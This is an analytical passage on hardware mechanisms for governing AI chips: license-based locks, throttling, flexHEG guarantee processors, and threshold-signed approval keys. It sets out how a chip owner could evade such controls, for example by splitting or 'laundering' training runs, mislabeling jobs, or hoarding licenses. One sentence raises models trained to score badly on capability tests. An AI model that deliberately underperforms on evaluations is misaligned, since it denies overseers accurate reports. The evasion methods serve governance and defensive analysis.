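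The lock creates a new danger because somebody could use it to stop chips that have approval. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore aims to prevent people from using large numbers of chips without authorization and from using the lock to block legitimate work, leak data or alter a computation.

### What the lock has to do

Petrie concludes that the lock has to be a "deadman's switch". The chip starts in the off state and works only while it has recent approval, so disconnecting it eventually stops it. If the states instead persuaded Nvidia to build an "off" command into its GPUs, the company running the GPUs could block the command by unplugging the network cable.

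The check also has to block every useful operation until it passes. The ready state in CC mode comes close, but any administrator can set it, and it does not apply in CC-Off. An outside lock would have to work in every mode and cover every path through the chip, because the company could rewrite its training software to use any path left unguarded.

The company must not be able to forge an approval, so the authority signs each one and the chip checks the signature. The public key for this check has to be stored where the company can't change it. Otherwise the company could replace it with its own key and sign its own approvals.

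The company could still save a copy of a genuine approval and use it again. The chip can prevent this by generating a fresh nonce for each request and accepting only an approval that contains it. This reverses the roles in attestation, since the GPU picks the nonce and the authority signs it. The chip could instead record the approvals it has used, in memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state.

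Finally, the approval has to expire. If it were permanent, the authority could refuse only once, before it knew what the company would do with the chips. If it expires, as a usage license does, the authority can refuse at each renewal. An expiry date would again require a clock that the owner can't turn back, so it is easier for the license to expire after the chip has done a set amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues list several things the chip could count to measure that work, including clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy and data moved to memory.

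None of this requires a permanent network connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a chip can verify a license offline and that someone can deliver the next one by hand. This is why the scheme is called offline licensing. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make it one part of a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a different condition, under which new chips would have to prove where they are to function.

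### Petrie's firmware design

The quickest way to build such a lock is in firmware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, designed a minimal version based on earlier proposals for offline licensing. Each license is a small signed file that identifies one chip, has its own number and grants a set amount of use, which is 10¹⁵ clock cycles in the paper's example.

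After secure boot, the chip would go through these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any license used before, that the amount is sensible (not negative, for instance) and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no license passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computing.
4. If a license passes, the chip stores its number and adds the granted amount to a meter.
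5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so 10¹⁵ cycles last a little under seven days. To let the AI company work for another week, the states would sign 2,000 of these files, one for each GPU. The company could request them by email and carry them on a disk into an air-gapped building.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. The lock only has to turn the chip on or off, so it doesn't need to recognize what the chip is computing. It should therefore be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some cards in 2021, which had to tell mining apart from other work.

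The design needs secure memory to record which licenses the chip has used. With ordinary flash memory, the company could copy the contents, use a license, then restore the copy and use the license again. The chip could instead record each license by blowing an eFuse, a microscopic fuse that nobody can reset, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses one fuse, a GPU with 100 fuses that has to last five years needs licenses of about 18 days each. With 50 fuses, each license would have to last more than a month, and the authority would take longer to stop a run.

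In Petrie's alternative, the chip sends a request containing random data each time it starts, and accepts only a reply to that request. The chip then needs no record of old licenses, but it must contact the regulator at every restart. In the basic version, a power cut also makes the chip lose whatever remained of its current license.

An owner who expected a refusal could save up licenses and keep running the chip long after the regulator stopped signing new ones. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licenses, regulators demand a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones. If a signed firmware release has a security flaw, an owner could also keep using that release indefinitely on chips that nobody had updated since.

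### Could the firmware lock reach installed chips?

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware lock could be ready within a year, with a proof of concept after about three months. The H100 seems to have the features such a lock needs. According to Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes, a security controller checks the card's firmware and prevents it from being rolled back to older versions. Rollback protection itself needs secure memory, but the brief doesn't specify how much is free for recording licenses.

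Nvidia would also have to choose where to put the check. Part of the H100's firmware comes with the driver, which the owner chooses. If the check were in that part, the owner might avoid it by installing an older driver with older signed firmware. Nvidia could put the check in the firmware stored on the card, or extend the rollback protection to cover both parts.

The larger obstacle is that the owner has to install the update and then raise the chip's minimum firmware version, a setting that can't be lowered, so that the old firmware stops working. An attestation report could prove that the owner has done both, though Petrie was not sure that current reports include the minimum version.

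Petrie lists some ways to make owners cooperate. A government could require the update by law, make it a condition of easy approval for future chip exports, or persuade manufacturers to tie it to the warranty. A cloud company that wants next year's GPUs would probably comply. Retrofitting would work less well on the owners who worry the states most, because a buyer of smuggled GPUs has no warranty or export approval to lose, and the AI company may already own every chip it needs.

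The update would also need Nvidia's signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note a partial exception in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Several companies make the components on an accelerator card, and one of them might be able to put a lock in its own component's firmware.

They also consider adding a device to existing machines, either in a spare PCIe slot or in place of the network card or the baseboard management controller. An owner can detach such a device more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so the device and the GPU would need to share a tamper-resistant enclosure. A monitoring device might also need to read the GPU's memory directly, which CC mode blocks.

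### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware lock is a single point of failure. Petrie's later design replaces it with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation and needs its own license. An owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The later discussion of tampering covers how hard that would be for a well-equipped owner.

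Petrie describes the following cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance in every block is 0, and the block's operation is disabled.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
3. The chip collects the nonces, and the owner passes them to the authority.
4. The authority signs a license for each nonce.
5. Each block checks the signature on its license and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
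6. The allowance falls by one each time the block performs its operation. At 0, the block stops.

The operation can be very simple. In Petrie's smallest example, the block is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. With the switch disabled, the data never reaches the circuits that need it. Other blocks might handle addition. A chip with even a few disabled blocks would give faulty results.

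The authority would need to set each switch's allowance carefully. A switch in a busy part of the chip will use up its allowance sooner than one in a quiet part, and the chip becomes useless once any essential block runs out. A license meant to last a week could therefore last four days for one program and nine for another. An owner might redesign its software to use the busiest blocks less. The paper doesn't discuss this variation, but testing real workloads on a prototype would show how large it is.

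The authority's public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it after manufacture. In the firmware design, the firmware file contains the key, and Nvidia could change it by signing a new version. A permanent key gives the owner less to attack, but if somebody steals the authority's private key, the affected chips will accept the thief's licenses for as long as they work. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit how many chips one stolen key affects.

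### How much of the chip the blocks take up

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built compact versions with about 9,000 logic gates, and a gate takes roughly four transistors:

9,000 gates × 4 transistors = 36,000 transistors

Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

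A footnote in the paper estimates the chance that a new nonce happens to match an old one, which would let an owner reuse a license. It multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licenses per block per day and five years, and gets 36 × 10¹² licenses. The product is actually 3.65 × 10¹². The printed figure fits 10,000 blocks per chip, so either the number of blocks or the total is wrong by a factor of ten. The conclusion survives in both cases, since there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces:

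(36 × 10¹²) / (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 10⁻²⁵

With 1,000 blocks, the chance is ten times smaller still. If an owner made one block produce a million nonces a second for five years, the chance of a match would be about two in 100 billion.

The number of blocks matters more for the daily running of the scheme. Petrie estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which is roughly right for 1,000 nonces, but 10,000 nonces would take 160 kilobytes. Even the smaller amount may worry the operator of an air-gapped data center, who would have to let unreadable random numbers out of the building at every renewal. For a company with 100,000 GPUs and 10,000 blocks on each, the authority would have to issue a billion signatures per renewal, so software would have to do the signing.

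The main design has another gap. A block stores no secret, so a thief has nothing to extract, but the block also can't prove where its nonce came from. An owner with approval for 1,000 chips could switch off 100 of them and send in nonces from 100 smuggled ones. The authority would still control the total amount of computing, but it couldn't control which chips were used unless the nonces carried some proof of origin. The GPU's existing attestation key might supply that proof.

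Petrie recommends mixing several types of block on the same chip, in case one type has an unknown flaw. Some would use a counter instead of random numbers, some would use different cryptography, and others would use no cryptography and compare the license with a long stored secret.

| | Firmware lock (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it could cover | New ones, and installed ones if the owner updates them | Only new designs |
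| Number of checks | One | Thousands |
| Defense against reused licenses | A record of used licenses | A fresh nonce for each block |
| Location of the authority's public key | Firmware signed by the manufacturer | The circuit itself |
| What it counts | Clock cycles | Operations by each block |
| After a power cut | The rest of the license is lost | Every allowance returns to 0 |

### Halting or slowing down

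A chip without a license could slow down instead of stopping. This would disrupt a hospital less if its renewal arrived late, but it might not stop a determined company.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated circuits that slow an A100, the predecessor of the H100, by restricting resources in its fast internal memory. Cutting one of these resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and the change took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. The circuits needed fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which are cells that each store one bit. Different restrictions affected different stages of the work. For instance, a smaller cache slowed the model while it processed a question but hardly affected it while it generated the answer.

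They tested models answering questions, so the effect on training could be different. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip. They don't specify who would trigger the slowdown, but a trigger from outside must carry a valid cryptographic signature.

An 80% cut still leaves a fifth of the performance, so 100,000 slowed GPUs could do as much as 20,000 normal ones. An earlier proposal from the research organization RAND would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its speed, so 100,000 of them would be about as useful as 1,000 normal ones.

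### How long a refusal takes to work

An authority that refuses to renew a license does not stop the chip at once. The chip continues until its current allowance is gone. The amount of computing that an owner can still do is at most

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds left on the license

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large training run. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 H100s do

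100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations per day

Petrie's example of 10¹⁵ clock cycles gives a license of almost exactly seven days, which allows up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company could therefore renew its licenses on Monday, start training a new model that afternoon, and pass the European threshold before the weekend, even if it learned on Tuesday that the authority would not renew them again.

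| License length | Most that 100,000 H100s can do before halting |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 18 days (100 spare fuses, five-year life) | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

These figures are worst cases, since the chips will on average have half a license left if the authority decides at a random moment. But newer chips raise the figures, because a B200 is about twice as fast as an H100. Saved licenses would also raise them, and four unused weekly licenses on top of the current one would take the company past 10²⁶ operations.

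The authority would have to renew the licenses of 100,000 H100s at least every 2.9 days to keep the remainder below 10²⁵ operations. The company with 2,000 H100s does only about 7 × 10²² operations a day and would need almost five months to reach 10²⁵, so monthly licenses would be safe enough for it. The authority could give larger sites shorter licenses, provided that owners couldn't combine chips from many small sites in one training run.

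If the connection to the authority fails, every chip halts when its license runs out, even if its owner has done nothing wrong, and a shorter license leaves less time to restore the connection. Petrie therefore recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. A hospital would probably want licenses that last weeks, but an authority that feared a sudden dangerous advance would want them to last hours, and I see no length that satisfies both.

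### Can anyone build it?

Ansari surveyed the proposals in April 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware. The rating "requires R&D" means a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has set out a clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies turn customers away | Currently deployable |
| Software checks of a chip's location | Near-term |
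| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Usage licenses that hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Several parties must approve a training run cryptographically | Speculative |

The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and chipmakers may have made progress they haven't published. Ansari's statement that GPU confidential computing doesn't support several GPUs at once is already out of date, since on Blackwell it now covers eight. The change affects the ratings for attestation more than those for off-switches.

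Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block, because protection against power measurements and deliberate voltage faults takes extra circuitry. The criticism is fair, but it barely affects the overall design, because even if every block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. It is harder to fit thousands of blocks into a chip without slowing it down, and to make sure that a faulty block doesn't disable a chip whose owner has a license. According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured Petrie's blocks or tested them against physical attacks.

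The closest thing to a working example is on a much smaller device. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The gate is the processor's only route to the part of the chip that does the AI calculations, and it opens only for work that a separate circuit board has approved. In tests with a small language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones, and it added about ten microseconds to each start.

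The experiment supports the lock's logic but doesn't show that the lock would withstand an attack by the chip's owner. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes that the attacker can't reset or reconfigure the chip, since a reset erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs. But the AI company can reset its own chips. Petrie's blocks withstand resets better, because a reset returns their allowances to 0 and leaves the hardwired key in place.

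The label "Requires R&D" therefore seems right for the security blocks. It may be a little too pessimistic for the firmware lock, which uses features the H100 already has, although Nvidia would have to write and sign the lock.

New hardware would also take years to take effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add a lock to all the leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the chipmakers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari gives a total of six to eight years or more, although the estimates behind that total add up to 5.5 to 8 years.

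Ansari worries that this could be too late. Governments can impose a lock on new chips only while a few companies make nearly all of them, and in Ansari's pessimistic scenario that concentration has eroded by about 2032. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues point out, manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips without a lock. A firmware lock could slow that growth much sooner if Nvidia loaded it at the factory, but this would not cover the AI company's 2,000 H100s, which have already shipped.

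## Could approval cover a particular run instead of computing in general?

Suppose the states don't mind if the AI company with 2,000 H100s simulates battery materials, but want to stop it from training its dangerous model. A usage license can't allow one and block the other, because it gives each GPU a number of clock cycles that the company can use for either job. To stop only the training run, the states would need hardware that identifies the job, accepts an approval for that job alone and blocks all other work.

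The approval could be a short signed file:

approval = Sign(private key, H(program) ‖ H(data) ‖ GPUs ‖ operations ‖ expiry)

The two hashes tie the approval to one program and one set of data. The other entries specify which GPUs may take part, how many operations they may perform and when the approval ends.

Small systems already tie approval to particular jobs. El-Hadedy's FPGA gate opens only for approved jobs, and in Google DeepMind's double-blind test, the TEE runs code only after both sides approve it. It is much harder to make thousands of GPUs run only the approved job when their owner wants to run something else.

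### The guarantee processor and the interlock

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexHEG, a design meant to let approval cover a particular run, based on an idea by coauthor David "davidad" Dalrymple. It adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small separate computer that checks the chip's work against a set of rules and can block it. The enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor and wipes their secret keys if somebody breaks in, so the scheme is only as secure as the enclosure.

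Nvidia's GPUs already contain security processors, but their designs are secret. The guarantee processor would ideally be open source, so that rival states could inspect it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers, running the same check on each and comparing the results.

In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the chip. Petrie and Aarne call this an interlock. It can inspect or stop whatever passes through, so outsiders don't have to trust the inside of the GPU. It also encrypts what leaves the enclosure, and the cost depends on where the interlock sits. At about 75 operations per byte, on an H100 that can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second:

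share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Position of the interlock | Data per second | Cost of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the GPU and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |
| On the NVLink connections | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
| On the PCIe route to the network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne favor the last position and would build the interlock into the network card, which data centers can replace without redesigning the GPU. Amazon already installs its own cards in Nvidia's racks. But GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card. This gap is tolerable for the largest training runs, because a single rack is too slow to complete one. A rack of 72 B200s, each with a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilization, would need more than five years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

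### Approving a cluster

Large training runs need many GPUs that exchange data constantly. An authority can therefore limit a run by controlling which GPUs can read one another's messages:

1. The company declares which GPUs will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from this which GPUs its own will send to.
3. It asks the authority for permission, and receives a signed approval and those GPUs' public keys.
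4. It generates a random session key, encrypts it with each public key and sends it out.
5. The receiving processors decrypt the session key, check the approval and use the key to read incoming data.

The states could approve 500 of the company's GPUs for the battery simulation. If the company connected the other 1,500, those GPUs would receive only ciphertext. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version without an authority, in which each processor looks up the public keys in a local table.

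To save work, each GPU uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who broke into one device could therefore read everything its senders transmit and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with their private keys, which would expose forgeries.

### Changing the rules

A rule written in 2026 may make little sense in 2028, so the guarantee processor can install new rules if a quorum of key holders has signed them. An owner who disliked a new rule could decline to install it, so each usage license would name the oldest version of the rules allowed, and the processor would stop a chip with an older version. If licenses lasted three months, the owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

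Some jobs could be exempt from licensing. An authority could sign a popular model, together with its safeguards, as permanently safe, and any chip could then run it without a license. Most chips used only to answer users' questions might never need one. But the authority could not withdraw the exemption, so if it signed the hospital's diagnostic model and later learned that the model was dangerous, the hospital could keep running it.

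### Telling one job from another

The interlock receives streams of numbers, and multiplying matrices for a battery simulation looks much like multiplying them for a language model. Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to tell what a job is.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs for auditors | The processor stores hashes of random memory snapshots, and the company later supplies the data and code that explain them | Auditors see trade secrets, and the run has already happened |
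| Automatic scanning | Software classifies the job from its power use, network traffic and instructions | The owner can adjust a forbidden job until it passes |
| Declared operations | The company declares each operation, and the processor checks a sample | It needs years of research |
| Restricted programming tools | Developers can reach the chip only through tools that lack the forbidden functions | Developers have to rewrite their software |

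They recommend putting the most ambitious research into declared operations. The processor would repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. If it repeats a fraction p of them and the company falsifies m, the chance that the company escapes detection is

(1 − p)ᵐ

Petrie and Aarne would like a processor that can keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, so p, the chance that it checks any given operation, would be about 1/192. A company that falsified 1,000 operations would escape detection about 0.5% of the time, if the processor chose its samples at random and read the real data.

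Repeating declared calculations doesn't reveal undeclared ones. The company could report its battery simulation accurately and train the forbidden model in the time left over. To rule this out, the company's declared jobs and proven idle time would have to add up to the full capacity of its chips. Petrie and colleagues call this "compute accounting".

Most of this has yet to be built. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned one flexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use at high resolution. The projects in their development plan would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. They put the cost at $10 million to $100 million and thought deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing hardware. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chipmakers to build them in.

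### Could existing security features do the job?

TEEs can already supply part of the evidence. Petrie and Aarne point to Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, which were developing records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a session key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the complete logs can then confirm that a particular program processed particular data. But an owner can train a forbidden model outside the TEE, where nothing records the run.

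The GPU's own processors are better placed to block work. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control cores in each GPU, and some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which has access to the whole chip, including its memory controllers. These cores are on the same piece of silicon as the circuits they would monitor, so an owner would find it hard to tamper with the connection between them. But Nvidia would again have to supply the firmware, and outsiders would struggle to confirm what it does.

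Petrie and Aarne also suggest combining the two. The firmware would require a usage license, which the authority would renew only after auditors had received evidence that recent work followed the rules. For example, the AI company might receive one-week licenses and hand over its signed logs at the end of each week. The license meter would show how many cycles each GPU had used, and the logs would have to account for all of them.

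This is probably the quickest route to control over particular runs, but the refusal comes a week late. In that week, the company's 2,000 H100s could do about 5 × 10²³ operations of forbidden training. The states could accept this delay if the forbidden run would take months, but not if it would take days.

### Splitting and relabeling a training run

Suppose the states require special approval for any run above 10²⁴ operations, about two weeks' work for the company's GPUs. The company could divide its training into ten jobs and declare each one separately.

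Petrie and Aarne's answer is to attach a count to the data. Each interlock keeps a log with an entry for every GPU whose work could have influenced the data it holds, and sends the log along with any data that leaves. The receiver updates its own log one GPU at a time:

new entry for GPU i = max(own entry for i, received entry for i)

Adding up the entries gives the number of operations behind a result. Suppose GPU A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A could add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. Separate entries for A and B give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million GPUs would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that GPUs exchange during training.

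If the ten jobs pass results to one another, their counts merge and the total exceeds the limit. To get around the limit, the company could stop a job just below it, copy out the half-trained model and load it as ordinary data into a "new" job, whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne call this "laundering".

They propose two defenses. An auditor could inspect large incoming files and sign their hashes, or the interlock could accept a large file only if its hash had existed for some months, which a public record such as a blockchain could prove. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But a run split into ten pieces needs only nine restarts, so the minimum delay is 27 months, plus the training time. Small inputs such as users' questions could enter without delay, up to a recorded total.

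The count doesn't catch jobs that never exchange data. The company could therefore train several networks as separate jobs, each below the limit, and then combine them into a mixture of experts, a model in which each network handles some of the inputs. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest that regulators look for many similar runs happening at the same time. They would also set the limits low enough to leave a margin.

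The company could also lie about what its GPUs are doing. It might report that 80% of them answer customers' questions and 20% train models, when all of them are training. Network traffic could expose the lie, since ordinary training moves far more data between GPUs than answering questions does. But in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, the GPUs spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when they serve customers.

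Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record every job in a database, with its type, the model involved and the GPU-hours it used. They concede that the basic version would not withstand serious cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A company with 100,000 H100s that hid 6% of its computing could still perform 10²⁵ hidden operations in about seven weeks.

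### An approved program with new data

The same training program can learn from X-rays or from papers on dangerous viruses. If the states approve only the program's hash, the company can change the data and keep the approval. The states therefore have to approve the data too. The guarantee processors can record a hash of everything the program reads. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a company could show it used only datasets that auditors had already examined.

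This works best when the data stay fixed, because even a small correction would require a new approval or a rule that allows such changes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data during the run, so nobody can hash it all in advance. The authority would instead have to approve the program that sets the tasks and scores the answers.

Data can also contain instructions. If the approved program is an interpreter, which carries out whatever code it reads, approving it without fixing its input permits almost any computation. There is also no general method for predicting a program's behavior from its code. Petrie and Aarne would avoid this problem by logging operations as they happen, but the authority would then be judging a run that had already begun.

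### A permitted model used for a forbidden purpose

Suppose the health regulator lets doctors use the hospital's model to diagnose patients but forbids insurers from using it to reject customers. An insurer could send the model the same record a doctor would. The GPU would perform the same operations and produce the same answer, so the regulator could not identify the forbidden use from any measurement of the chip.

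Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this limit with an example from computer security. A model that searches software for weaknesses does the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, and the hardware can enforce a rule only where the computation differs.

It can still enforce some conditions on who uses a model and how. The rules could let the model run only on approved devices and with a filter that rejects certain requests. They could also require a verified connection to a particular user, so the regulator could admit doctors and exclude insurers. But a doctor could pass the answer to an insurer, and only an inspection, a whistleblower or some other source outside the chip would reveal that.

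### Are operation counts a useful trigger?

Requiring approval for every job would overwhelm the authority, so most proposals start with a threshold. A threshold on the number of operations is attractive because the hardware can count them without anyone deciding what a model is for. But this threshold is useful only if dangerous models need more operations than harmless ones.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. If the states had required approval only above 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic could have trained most of those models without seeking approval.

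On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Smaller clusters, which such agreements might leave unmonitored, could be enough to train a powerful model. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then would cut the requirement to about a third:

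(3 × 10²⁶) / 3 = 10²⁶

These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. One more improvement of the same size would bring the requirement down to about 3 × 10²⁵. The authority could easily lower its threshold to keep up, because flexHEG's rules can be updated, but each reduction would subject smaller owners and more ordinary work to the rule.

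| Threshold | Time for 2,000 H100s to reach it | Time for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 weeks | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 5 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 4 years | 4 weeks |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies set shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital. A limit on loss alone would have treated all three alike, and might encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

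An operation count is therefore more useful for choosing which runs to examine closely than for proving that a run below the threshold is safe. A threshold would still catch the largest runs, and an authority could also test what the model can do. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could run such tests at intervals during training and block further training if the model scored too high. A company could train its model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult open problem".

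## Who would hold the approval keys, and what power would that give them?

A signed approval proves only that somebody used the right private key. Before the states can stop the AI company with 2,000 H100s, they have to decide who may use that key. Anyone who can sign alone can let a dangerous training run start, or shut down a harmless one.

### One government or one company

The simplest choice is a single government, which already has courts and inspectors and can decide quickly. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe licenses that each chip would need from the government of the country where it operates. They warn that this would give a government far more power over individual users. It could refuse a license to a hospital or newspaper that had annoyed its officials. The arrangement also wouldn't help other states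 stop a dangerous run if the AI company's own government wanted it to go ahead.

Nvidia would be the quickest choice, because it already signs the firmware for every GPU it makes. But it earns its money from the companies it would have to refuse, and some of them design rival chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that a lock controlled by one vendor or one country could entrench the companies that already dominate the market. The US government could also use its legal power over Nvidia to make it grant or refuse approval, so it would partly control Nvidia's key.

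The states could instead share the power among several holders, under a rule about how many must sign.

| Who holds the key | Who can approve a run | Who can block it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | That government | That government | It can favor its own companies |
| Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia | It profits from saying yes |
| Five holders, any one signs | Each holder alone | Only all five together | The most permissive holder decides |
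| Five holders, three sign | Any three | Any three | The holders may not be independent |
| Five holders, all sign | Only all five together | Each holder alone | One holder can stop everybody |

### Signing without assembling the key

When several parties hold shares of the key to a model's weights, a trusted execution environment has to rebuild the key to decrypt the weights. Threshold signing lets the parties sign without rebuilding the key. Each holder uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one. Companies already protect cryptocurrency this way, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields.

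The chip then checks one signature against one public key, as it would if a single government had signed. But an ordinary threshold signature doesn't reveal which three holders took part. The chip could instead store five public keys and count the valid signatures, which would leave a clearer record of who signed. In Petrie's design, though, each of the thousands of security blocks would then have to check three signatures for every license.

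### What a quorum gains and costs

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker captures any given holder, by bribing its staff, stealing its share or putting pressure on its government. A single key then has a 10% chance of capture. Under a three-of-five rule, the attacker needs at least three holders. If the five risks are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

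or about 0.9%. The three terms cover the capture of exactly three, four and five holders.

The same sum gives the risk of deadlock. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a license is due, three-of-five fails when three or more are missing, which again happens about 0.9% of the time. Five-of-five fails if even one is missing:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance of deadlock |
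|---|---|---|
| Single key | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10% figures are only illustrations, and the deadlock risk applies to every renewal. With weekly licenses, a three-of-five quorum would have about a 36% chance of missing at least one renewal in a year:

1 − (1 − 0.00856)⁵² = 0.36

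The holders could reduce this by starting each renewal several days early, to give a holder with a broken server time to fix it.

An attacker might also want to stop chips. Under a k-of-n rule, it takes k holders to approve and n − k + 1 to block, so raising k makes the power to approve harder to abuse but the power to refuse easier. With five holders, for example, raising k from three to four lowers the number needed to block from three to two.

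The holders can soften this by using different rules for different actions. Petrie and colleagues note that a license could require a signature from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them, or all of them. Ordinary computing might need only one signature, while a very large training run might need five.

### Holders that fail together

The calculation depends heavily on the five risks being independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Suppose three of the five holders are close allies and always follow the largest of them. An attacker who captures that government gets three signatures, so the chance of capture goes back up to 10% and the quorum is no safer than a single key.

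A shared weakness has a similar effect. Suppose all five holders keep their shares in the same model of security device, and there is a 2% chance that somebody finds a flaw that opens every one of them. Adding this to the separate 10% risks gives

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856 = 0.028

This is more than three times the original figure. Adding more holders can't reduce it below 2%, but using devices from different makers can.

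A war, a damaged undersea cable or a diplomatic quarrel could also make several holders unavailable at once. The five holders should therefore be under different governments and use different suppliers and networks, but these differences may make it harder for them to agree.

### Five signatures for one training run

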